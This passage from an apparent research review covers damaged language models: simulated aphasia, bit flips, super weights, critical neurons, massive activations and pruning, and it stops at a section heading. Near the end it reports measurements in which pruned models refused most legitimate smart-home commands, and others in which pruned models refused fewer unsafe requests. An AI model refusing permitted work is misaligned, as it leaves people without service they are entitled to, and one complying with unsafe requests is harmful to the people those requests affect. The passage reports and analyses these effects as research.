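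The researchers scored the models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test on which a score below 93.8 out of 100 indicates aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even a small drop would have put them below the cutoff. Damaging the chosen parts lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random parts. After the Broca lesion, OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes". After the Wernicke lesion, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model."

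The two lesions had more distinct effects in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, than in OLMo. In OLMo, both lesions produced similarly low scores, and the parts chosen for the two types of aphasia were important for much the same grammatical tasks. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion, and the chosen experts were more distinctly linked to particular grammatical tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the experts make deficits more localised.

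The clinical scores are weak evidence that different lesions cause different deficits, because they combine speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number. A lesion that lowers this number more than another may just do more damage overall. Only a double dissociation between these abilities would show two different deficits. The training data was also uneven, with 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and 63 of Wernicke's.

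The links between experts and grammatical tasks are better evidence, because they show a difference in kind. But the router may create some of this difference by sorting the tokens, as Wang and colleagues recognise and as inneratom-ai found in two other mixtures of experts. The cause matters a great deal for the claim that the experts resemble specialised regions of the brain, but hardly at all for knowing what breaks, since losing an expert harms the tokens that the router would have sent to it.

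### Similar errors and similar organisation

Roll and colleagues checked patients and models for the same detailed list of symptoms, and found large differences. They used 6,000 samples of speech, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the damaged models' responses, and trouble finding words in 22.2% and 0.3%. Repetition loops were more common in the models, at 43.4% compared with 10.9% for people.

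Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. Speech-language pathologists had labelled 306 human texts and 255 model texts by hand. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the definition of a classical type of aphasia, but none of the model texts did. When Roll and colleagues looked for such matches, however, they found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others. The patterns of symptoms that went together were moderately correlated between people and models (0.37), but the correlation fell to almost zero (0.035) when the models chose their words with some randomness.

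Part of the gap comes from comparing transcribed speech with writing. People hesitate and restart sentences when they talk, while an undamaged model almost never does so in text. The automatic scoring adds uncertainty, since another model agreed with Gemini no better than chance on two of the symptoms most relevant to MLP damage. Zeroing one matrix of a small model is also only one way to damage a network. Strong noise made LLaVA produce non-words far more often, so the rates depend on the method of damage as well as on the model.

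These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the conclusion. The South Carolina group, which used broader categories, also found that its model made too few word-form errors. In the group's layer-by-layer results, real words that merely sound like the right one made up at most about 8% of LLaVA's answers on average for any one layer, compared with about 38% of answers from patients who mainly make such errors. This is probably because people assemble words from sounds, while a language model chooses tokens, which are often whole words or large pieces of words.

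A patient and a damaged model can receive the same error label for different reasons. A patient who gives no answer may know what the picture shows but be unable to find the word. Fridriksson and colleagues note that when a model gives no answer, the cause is often a general breakdown in producing text. A test that records both as "no response" counts them as a match.

Semantic errors are also weak evidence that language models are organised like the brain, since even Hinton and Shallice's small reading network made them. Any system that represents "peas" and "corn" similarly is likely to confuse them when damaged, whether or not it resembles a brain in other ways.

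Fridriksson told Europa Press that the correspondence is between patterns of failure, not between structures. The BLUM preprint proposes a more direct test, which would start from patients and look for the damage that best reproduces each one's errors. If patients with semantic problems consistently matched damage to the middle layers, and patients with word-form problems matched damage to different layers, the case for a shared organisation would be much stronger. The picture-naming study already searches this way, but the clearest pattern it reports is that more severely affected patients match heavier damage, which could also happen with a model organised nothing like the brain.

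## Random faults, and the few neurons whose loss stops a model

Yang and colleagues disabled a language model with 13 billion weights by adding strong noise to one of its 40 layers. Hardware faults also damage models, usually on a much smaller scale. A high-energy particle or an ageing chip can flip a single bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without warning. Most such flips have no visible effect on a language model. But a few numbers inside these models matter so much that losing one, or a handful together, leaves the model unable to write a sentence.

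### One flipped bit

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, while the models answered 13 sets of test questions. Some flips changed a weight, which then stayed wrong for the rest of the answer, and others changed the result of a single calculation. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models when the fault occurred as they produced the first token of an answer.

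| Questions | No fault | Fault in a calculation | Fault in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| Yes or no (BoolQ) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |

Faults reduced scores most on the programming test, where the models kept about 88% of their correct answers. On most of the 13 tests they kept well over 90%. These are net figures, because a flip can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Multiple-choice questions were more sensitive to a fault in a calculation, because the first token is the answer. In longer answers, a damaged weight did more harm because it affected every later token too.

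Faults also do more damage at some points in a long answer than at others. When Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token of one mathematical solution, the faults made almost no difference at most positions, but at two of them they lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest that the rest of the reasoning depends on such tokens, for example a number used in the next calculation.

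Faults in the last few layers did slightly more harm than faults elsewhere. On the science questions, one model scored between 81.3% and 82.2% after a fault in any of its first 29 layers, and about 80.3% after a fault in one of the last three. By contrast, Roll and colleagues found that zeroing whole weight matrices did the most damage in early layers. The two results are compatible because later layers can dilute one wrong number but can't replace the computation of a missing matrix.

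### Why the exponent matters most

The average hides a large difference between bits. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format called float16, which uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. Except for very small numbers and a few special codes, the value is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

Flipping a bit in the fraction changes the number by at most half its value. Switching on the top bit of the exponent raises the exponent by 16, which multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

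| Bit flipped | What 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.00999 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.0139 |
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.02 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 655 |

This bit is off in every number smaller than 2, which includes most of the numbers in a language model. Switching it on in a number between 1 and 2 gives infinity or an invalid value. In numbers of 2 or more, the bit is already on, so flipping it makes them tiny, which is much like deleting them.

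Huang and colleagues tested the bits separately on yes-or-no questions. One model scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% when the flip hit the top exponent bit. It scored between 80.5% and 92.9% with flips at other positions, so the figures for single positions are noisy. Even so, the top exponent bit could account for nearly all the damage from random flips. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so a loss of 21.2 points there would lower the average score by 1.3 points, which matches the average loss from random flips in the same model at the same stage.

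The storage format matters for the same reason. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, was the least resilient of the formats Huang and colleagues compared. It has eight exponent bits, and switching on the top one multiplies a number by about 3 × 10³⁸. Whole-number formats were the most resilient, because they have no exponent and a flip can't move a value outside a fixed range.

A flipped bit can also affect the ordinary program that runs the model. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected faults into the results of individual chip instructions, with 500 runs for each bit position tested. Flips in the lowest 13 of 32 bits were almost harmless. Flips in the middle range stopped the program in 17% to 33% of runs but rarely produced a wrong answer without warning. The top two bits were the most sensitive. So a fault that the network would tolerate may still crash the software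 around it, although the operator can at least see that something went wrong.

Larger numbers of random flips can occasionally be catastrophic. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a test on OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, which means roughly 200,000 flips at once in a model of this size. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%). When the researchers replayed the faults from some of those 26 trials one at a time, they found single flips that could reproduce the collapse on their own. Nearly all the other flips in those trials were apparently harmless.

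### Faults during training

A fault during training can have lasting effects, because the model may learn from a wrong result. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for wrong results that hardware produces without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that models trained on faulty machines reached a similar training loss to those trained on healthy ones, but that their weights drifted towards a different solution. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, would not have revealed the fault.

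Other faults are easier to notice. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights and saw faults cause invalid values that spread through the network, short spikes in the loss, and lasting changes in the weights. They largely removed the harm by repeating the latest training step whenever a monitor flagged a suspicious update.

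Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that exponents also matter in training. When a model is computing how to adjust its weights, the effect of a fault depends mainly on the exponents of the numbers involved. When it is computing its predictions, the effect depends mainly on where the fault occurs. The query and key calculations in the attention heads were the most sensitive, and faults there persistently changed the course of training. Protecting the model based on both findings kept training close to normal and slowed it by 1.65% to 6.76%.

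### One weight in seven billion

Random tests like these would almost never find the most important weight in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, because deleting one weight at random would hit it about once in seven billion tries. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this weight and set it to zero. They then restored it and instead removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some of which were larger.

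| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight shifted probability toward the most common tokens in the language, making commas about ten times as likely and full stops about five times as likely.

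The super weight connects one neuron in an early MLP block to one dimension of the residual stream. The other models Yu and colleagues examined also had super weights, mostly in early layers and never more than six per model. These weights stayed in the same places after the models were further trained to follow instructions.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using published locations. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above guessing. The model's choice on this test is whichever of the four given answers it rates most likely, and a model that can no longer write may still rank them fairly well.

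Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse isn't universal. But the result shows only that a weight's size doesn't reliably indicate its importance, as the 7,000 large weights in Llama-7B had already suggested. Some of these models may also have a weakness that no single deletion would reveal.

### Three neurons, or forty-five

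Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, removed what they call critical neurons from 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then set them to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Zeroing three neurons was enough in six models, and 13 or fewer were enough in 18 of the 21. The other three models took 23, 28 and 45.

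Model size made no clear difference to how many neurons had to be masked. Three were enough in both the smallest and the largest model, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 32 billion weights, needed 45. Even then it barely met the definition of collapse. Its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101, and masking up to 1,000 neurons didn't produce a hundredfold rise. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, so the damaged model was assigning nearly all its probability to wrong tokens.

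The decline is sudden. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and masked three neurons in turn.

| Neurons masked | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | 30,698 |

These figures are probabilities, so they avoid a problem with recording only a model's first choice, which can make a steady loss look sudden. Masking the second neuron divided the odds of "Paris" by about three, and masking the third divided them by roughly 170,000.

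In two smaller models, the researchers masked every combination of the four critical neurons they had found. The table gives the range of perplexity for each number of neurons masked.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

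Any one of the four is enough to keep the model working. Tests of single neurons therefore miss them, and a fault that removed a random 10% of neurons would remove all four only about once in 10,000 times. This redundancy may also help explain why Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in some models, since two of those were the versions of these Llama models without instruction tuning.

### What the study counts as a neuron

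Qin and colleagues report that the four neurons make up 6.43 parts per 100 million of the one-billion-weight model, which implies a total of about 62 million. That total matches neither the model's 131,072 hidden units (16 layers of 8,192) nor its weights, which number about 1.2 billion.

Researchers also count neurons differently, so the fractions in these papers are not comparable. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 hidden units, but *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* gives it 1,245,184 neurons by counting the channels of the attention heads as well as those of the MLP blocks. The rate that Qin and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B, which has the same layout, implies about 226 million. The number of neurons removed is more informative than a fraction such as "three out of 1.1 billion", which Qin and colleagues report for the largest model and which exaggerates how rare the neurons are.

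Most of the critical neurons are in the down matrix, through which the MLP block writes to the residual stream, rather than among the hidden units. A "neuron" there appears to be one number in the block's output, which combines contributions from every hidden unit in the block. Setting it to zero stops the whole block from writing to one dimension of the stream. The super weight of Llama-7B is also in a down matrix, and zeroing the output it contributes to would remove its effect too.

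Qin and colleagues also masked numbers inside the MLP blocks, which comes closer to deleting hidden units. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, masking the 1,000 highest-ranked numbers, about 0.4% of the model's hidden units, raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498. That is well past their tenfold threshold for collapse, although they describe the damage as mild. The model is therefore fragile by this count too, though much less so.

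In their random controls, masking 1,000 randomly chosen units of this kind in the one-billion-weight model raised perplexity from 17.9 to an average of 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. Since perplexity cannot fall much below its normal value, such a wide spread suggests that most trials did limited harm and a few masked units vital to the model.

### Two models that handle images

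The clearest result for hidden units comes from a model that answers questions about pictures. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, set hidden units to zero in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each of which joins an image-processing part to a language model with about seven billion weights. Removing five of LLaVA's roughly 352,000 hidden units made it produce nothing but end-of-text tokens. The same five units caused this collapse for all ten kinds of object pictured, including dogs, sofas and trains. Removing five random units had a negligible effect.

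InstructBLIP needed at least 1,200 units, and 10,600 for pictures of trains. Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked the units differently in the two models. For LLaVA they used only how active each unit was, while for InstructBLIP they multiplied this by a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the unit would affect the result. Qin and colleagues compared ways of ranking neurons and found that masking even 1,000 of those with the largest gradients did only limited damage.

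Another reason to doubt the difference is that InstructBLIP's language model descends from Llama-7B, which collapses when it loses one weight. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning doesn't change the location of such weights, so InstructBLIP may have a weakness that the search missed. Lu and colleagues note that their method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set.

When the image-processing parts were damaged, the models still wrote fluently but described the wrong things, for example a cat when the picture showed a car. In LLaVA, this required losing 17% to 30% of the units in the part that encodes the image. In InstructBLIP, losing just 30 to 150 of the 9,216 units in the component that passes visual information to the language model was enough. This is selective loss at the level of a whole module, as Hinton and colleagues expected in 1986, whereas losing the five units in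 the language model stops the model entirely.

The collapse was gradual at first by one measure. As the researchers removed the first four hidden units from LLaVA, a score for how well its descriptions matched the pictures fell from 31 to 21, about the level of random descriptions. Perplexity stayed almost flat until they removed the fifth, so measuring perplexity alone would have missed the earlier decline.

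### Very large numbers and normalisation

The best explanation so far involves massive activations. In many language models, one or a few dimensions of the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest at certain tokens. These values appear in an early layer, stay almost constant until near the last layer, and have the same size and position whatever the text is about. Yu and colleagues traced Llama-7B's massive activation to its super weight, and removing that weight made the activation 75% smaller.

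These values affect the rest of the residual stream because of normalisation. Before each attention or MLP step, the model divides the numbers in the residual stream by their root mean square, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This keeps signals in a steady range, but one enormous number raises the root mean square, which shrinks all the others.

Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions. Most hold numbers of about size 1, and four hold spikes of 1,000. The next table gives the size of an ordinary number after normalisation as the spikes disappear.

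| Spikes left | Size of an ordinary number after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Removing three of the four spikes doubles the ordinary numbers, but removing the last makes them another 16 times larger. The later layers then get larger signals than they ever received at that token in training. This would explain why a model can keep working with any one of four critical neurons left.

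While the spikes are present, they also dominate the normalised vector, so it is nearly the same for every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) argues that the model uses these near-constant vectors as if they were extra weights. In particular, they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads attend to when other tokens hold nothing useful. Without a sink, those heads would presumably mix in unneeded information from other tokens.

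This explains the general collapse. A massive activation has the same value in a sentence about France and in a line of code, so it can't represent either subject. Every later layer depends on it, so losing it harms all subjects together. After Qin and colleagues masked the critical neurons in three models with 70 to 72 billion weights, all three scored zero on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered every sample question with a string of backslashes. When the researchers searched one model using texts in five languages, they found the same three neurons each time.

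Another of their experiments fits the explanation particularly well. As well as zeroing the critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they multiplied the neurons' outputs by various factors.

| Outputs multiplied by | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of the spike did far less harm here than removing it. If later layers used the spike's content, reversing it should have done more harm. Normalisation depends on the size of a number and not on its sign, so a reversed spike shrinks the other values as before.

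Qin and colleagues reject a numerical explanation for the collapse. It was the same at three levels of numerical precision, and no invalid values appeared, which rules out rounding errors and overflow. They also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time, and the model still collapsed, but all the other layers kept their normalisation in each test. They report that masking left the normalisation values exactly the same in every layer. This is hard to explain when the model's output had changed completely, unless the values were the fixed weights of the normalisation step and not the signals passing through it.

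Size alone does not explain the collapse, however. Cutting the spikes in the example to 30% would matter little, but the real model had already collapsed at that point. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight of Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, average accuracy recovered only from 35.1% to 50.1%. Even this recovery may be overstated, because two of the seven scores in that average match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The super weight evidently matters in other ways too, such as through its smaller effects on ordinary tokens.

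The "keystone" neurons of *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* don't behave like a constant either. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fixing 90 of them at their average activity left accuracy at zero on all four tests, as switching them off did. Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B also scored zero, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. It could still predict text fairly well but could no longer give usable answers. A model can therefore score zero on every test without the kind of collapse that Qin and colleagues describe.

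Training may create massive activations because they make learning more stable. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that normalisation can amplify a training signal passing back through it by at most a factor inversely proportional to the root mean square. A spike that raises the root mean square 16-fold lowers this limit 16-fold, which could protect earlier layers from the strong signals that attention sinks produce. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the activations to a single layer in each model. Without that layer's MLP block, the activations faded away in deeper layers, and without the normalisation before that block, they persisted but were much smaller.

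### Compression and protection against faults

The most dangerous random fault makes a small number enormous, whereas losing a critical neuron makes an enormous number small. Normalisation can spread either error to every dimension of the residual stream. For example, if a flipped exponent bit writes a false 655 into a stream of 4,096 numbers of size 1, normalisation shrinks all the others about tenfold. Huang and colleagues found the down matrix to be the most error-prone part of a layer, which they attribute to the matrix squeezing many numbers into fewer. It may instead be because the matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream, where normalisation can spread its errors.

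The same extreme values make models harder to compress. To save memory, engineers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight as one of a few possible values. Suppose there are 16 evenly spaced values, and nearly all the weights lie between −1 and 1, but one is 10. Covering the whole range requires steps of 0.73, which leaves three or four values for all the ordinary weights. Cutting the outlier down to 1 allows steps of 0.13, but if the outlier is a super weight, the model collapses. Yu and colleagues avoid both problems by storing the super weight separately at full precision and cutting down the other outliers. A simple rounding method then worked on much larger blocks of weights than before.

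Pruning carries a similar risk. Removing the smallest weights will usually spare a super weight, because it tends to be large, but removing a random 1% of the weights in Llama-7B has a 1% chance of destroying the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to how such a model works, so removing whole experts to save memory can also be risky.

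Keeping a spare copy of six weights takes almost no memory and would protect a model against losing them, but not against a bit flip that makes any of the other billions of weights enormous. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips in stored weights, and *ReaLM* (2025) treats that problem as largely solved, which leaves errors in calculations. Huang and colleagues propose checking some of the matrix multiplications with a checksum. The computer adds up the inputs, multiplies the total by the matrix, and compares the result with the sum of the outputs. Any difference beyond rounding reveals an error. By checking only the matrices that don't expand the number of dimensions, which account for about 31% of the multiplication work, they could prevent 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy.

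A different design might remove part of the weakness. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without measurably worsening its predictions of text. If so, a language model doesn't need enormous values to work well, even though existing models depend on them. Nobody has reported whether a model without them survives the loss of any three or four neurons.

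## Which abilities a pruned language model loses first

Engineers who prune a network damage it deliberately, trying to remove the parts that matter least. They need a way to find those parts without deleting each one and testing the result.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed an early method. They defined a weight's saliency as the amount by which deleting it raises the network's error, and estimated it as

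s = h · u² / 2,

where u is the weight and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to it, which measures how sharply the error curves upwards when the weight changes. Training ends near a minimum, where the slope of the error is about zero, so the curvature is the first thing that counts. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.05. The larger weight is the safer one to delete.

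"Optimal Brain Damage" tested pruning on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits from US postcodes. With retraining, about 1,500 of the weights (60%) could be deleted with almost no change in the error. Deleting the smallest weights first did more damage than deleting the least salient ones, meaning those whose removal was estimated to raise the error least. Random deletion did so much more damage that it could not be plotted on the same scale.

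Adding up the saliencies of the deleted weights predicted the damage well for the first 800 or so deletions. After that the damage was worse than predicted, partly because the method ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights of 1 have to add up to 2, and the error is half the square of any shortfall. Deleting either one alone adds 0.5 to the error, so the method predicts an error of 1 for deleting both, but the actual error is 2. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) criticised the method for ignoring these interactions, and also warned that a small weight can be essential.

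The apparent damage to the digit-reading networks also depended on how it was measured. When Le Cun and colleagues removed a whole layer from an earlier version, its squared error on the training images rose tenfold, but it misread slightly fewer of the test digits.

### Average accuracy and unusual images

Pruned image classifiers looked almost undamaged when judged by their average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined individual classes and images. They trained 30 copies of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned copies. They counted a class as changed if pruning significantly raised or lowered its accuracy relative to the network's overall accuracy, and an image as changed if the pruned copies' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned copies.

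| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes changed, of 1,000 | Images changed, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The first row of changes is weak evidence. A test at the 5% level on 1,000 classes will flag about 50 by chance, and 68 is only slightly more. Storing the weights in a 16-bit format lowered accuracy by just 0.03 points, yet it changed the usual answer on 2,019 images. Probably about 2,000 images are such close calls that their usual answers would differ between any two groups of networks. But 637 classes is far more than chance would produce, and the classes that lost accuracy lost much more on average than the others gained.

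To find out what the changed images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones had changed. Of the changed images, 43.6% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%).

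Even before pruning, the networks got only about 40% of these images right, compared with 77% overall. Much of the ability lost to pruning was therefore weak to begin with. Damage spread evenly over a network can produce this pattern, as it did with the weak concepts in an earlier worked example.

### Removing layers

In language models, researchers usually compare abilities instead of classes. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and gave them arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Every answer was a single digit, and only the first token counted. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it only to 51.1%. Guessing a digit would be right about 10% of the time, so before retraining the pruned models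 kept roughly 30% of their original margin over guessing.

Removing a single layer usually made little difference to a model's summaries of news articles, but certain layers were vital for mathematics or programming, and their position varied from model to model. Without layer 23, a Qwen model often failed to close its brackets when writing code. In a controlled test, removing seven layers from the same model reduced its accuracy at supplying a missing closing bracket from 85% to 40%. Guessing among the three kinds of bracket would give about 33%.

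Shrestha and colleagues found that such failures often occurred separately from repetitive, rambling text, which earlier researchers had mainly blamed for them. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text when layers were removed around those whose loss hurt mathematics most. A Mistral model without layer 24 rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop.

Shrestha and colleagues also had another language model classify 100 wrong answers to mathematical word problems from the intact Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Faulty logic alone accounted for 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the retrained model's, while calculation errors alone rose from 14 to 23. The researchers correctly conclude that calculation errors cause a larger share of the failures after pruning, but the retrained model also failed on 71% of the problems instead of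 11%. Per 1,000 problems, failures from faulty logic alone therefore rose from about 70 to 470, and failures from calculation errors alone from about 15 to 160. Calculation failures grew by a larger factor, but faulty logic caused about two-thirds of the additional failures.

### Running fewer experts

Engineers can prune a mixture-of-experts model more mildly by running fewer experts for each token without deleting any. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*. In these models, a router ranks the experts for each token and gives each one a weight. The researchers ran only the highest-ranked experts and scaled up their weights to compensate. Running about two-thirds of the usual number preserved 98.8% of the models' scores on average, presumably because the router had already given the dropped experts the least weight.

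Further cuts did much more harm. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that normally runs four experts per token, kept 96.3% of its score on mathematics and code with two experts but 6.0% with one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally runs eight, kept 60.4% of its score on knowledge questions with two experts but only 13.5% on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues conclude that models retain knowledge after cuts that destroy their ability to reason at length.

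However, the knowledge questions were multiple-choice and the mathematics problems were not. Three of the four knowledge tests normally offer four options and the other offers two, so guessing would score about 31% on average, half of the intact model's 62.8%. The third column below subtracts 31 points from both scores before comparing them.

| Experts run per token | Knowledge, share of score kept | Knowledge, share kept above guessing | Mathematics and code, share kept |
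|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 61% | 74% |
| 2 | 60% | 21% | 14% |

With the correction, knowledge is damaged more than mathematics and code at both five and three experts. At two experts, mathematics and code are still damaged more, but the difference is seven points instead of 47. The correction is rough, since a damaged model may not guess evenly among the options. Still, much of the apparent resilience of this model's knowledge comes from the format of the test.

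### Function calls and the effect of guessing

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) made this correction themselves in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and tested six abilities. One was function calling, in which a model operates other software by writing a function's name and inputs in an exact format. The table shows the share of each score that remained before any retraining.

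| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |
| Knowledge | 76% | 57% | 87% | 72% |
| Knowledge above guessing | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |

Function calling and mathematics nearly vanished in every model. Knowledge scores held up well only before Dhoka and colleagues subtracted the 25% that guessing would score. The Llama model kept 76% of its original knowledge score, but that score was only 32% before pruning and about 24% afterwards, which is no better than chance. The abilities failed in much the same order in all four models, with a coefficient of 0.92, where 1 means identical orders. After correction for guessing, the coefficient fell to 0.62, and only the collapse of function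 calling and mathematics was common to all four.

After layer pruning and retraining, Shrestha and colleagues' Qwen model kept 55% of its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 33% of its score on mathematical word problems. Subtracting the score expected from guessing lowers the MMLU figure to 31%, slightly below the figure for mathematics. The same correction barely changes the comparison for their Llama model. It kept 97% of its MMLU score above guessing and 76% of its mathematics score, so knowledge was more robust in that model.

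The zero scores for function calling also need careful interpretation. After pruning, the small Llama model wrote a call that software could read in 6% of cases, and the Qwen model never did. Because they failed at the format, the test can't measure whether they could still choose the right function.

### Smart homes

In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned four Qwen models, trained them on smart-home commands and then tested them. The models controlled household devices through function calls, which the researchers split into parts. A call to set the brightness of the bedroom light to 50 has an operation (set), a device (the bedroom light), an argument (brightness) and a value (50).

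With 10% pruned, seven of the eight combinations of dense model and pruning method lost less than 0.6% accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply with heavier pruning. The mixture of experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, lost only 0.37% after the researchers deleted 70% of its experts. This is compatible with the collapse that Chen and colleagues saw with two experts, because the smart-home model still ran eight experts on every token and needed them only for one narrow subject, on which it had just had extra training. A test of general knowledge might have given a very different result.

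In the dense models, accuracy fell faster on the details of a command than on its general form. At 50% pruning, it had fallen by 24.2 points for the device, compared with 21.1 for the operation, and by 20.7 points for the value, compared with 14.5 for the argument. Operations and arguments come from a short list that recurs throughout the training data, while the right device and value depend on the particular home and request.

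How hard a command was for the intact model was a poor predictor of whether it would fail after pruning. Simple commands and impossible ones were both easy before pruning, but accuracy on simple commands fell faster, possibly because heavily pruned models increasingly refused to act. The intact Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the commands it could have carried out, but it refused 80.8% of them after one method removed half of the model. The pruned model also correctly withheld action on 99.9% of impossible commands, so a test containing only those would not have revealed the problem.

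Dhoka and colleagues found that pruning reduced refusals instead. Their intact models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. The two studies' settings were very different. Dhoka and colleagues measured refusals before retraining and detected them by looking for typical phrases, which a model that writes badly may fail to produce. Zhang and colleagues tested models after training on household commands, for which declining to act is often a simpler output than a precise command. Neither result supports a general rule about whether pruning makes models more or less cautious.

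### Why studies disagree about facts

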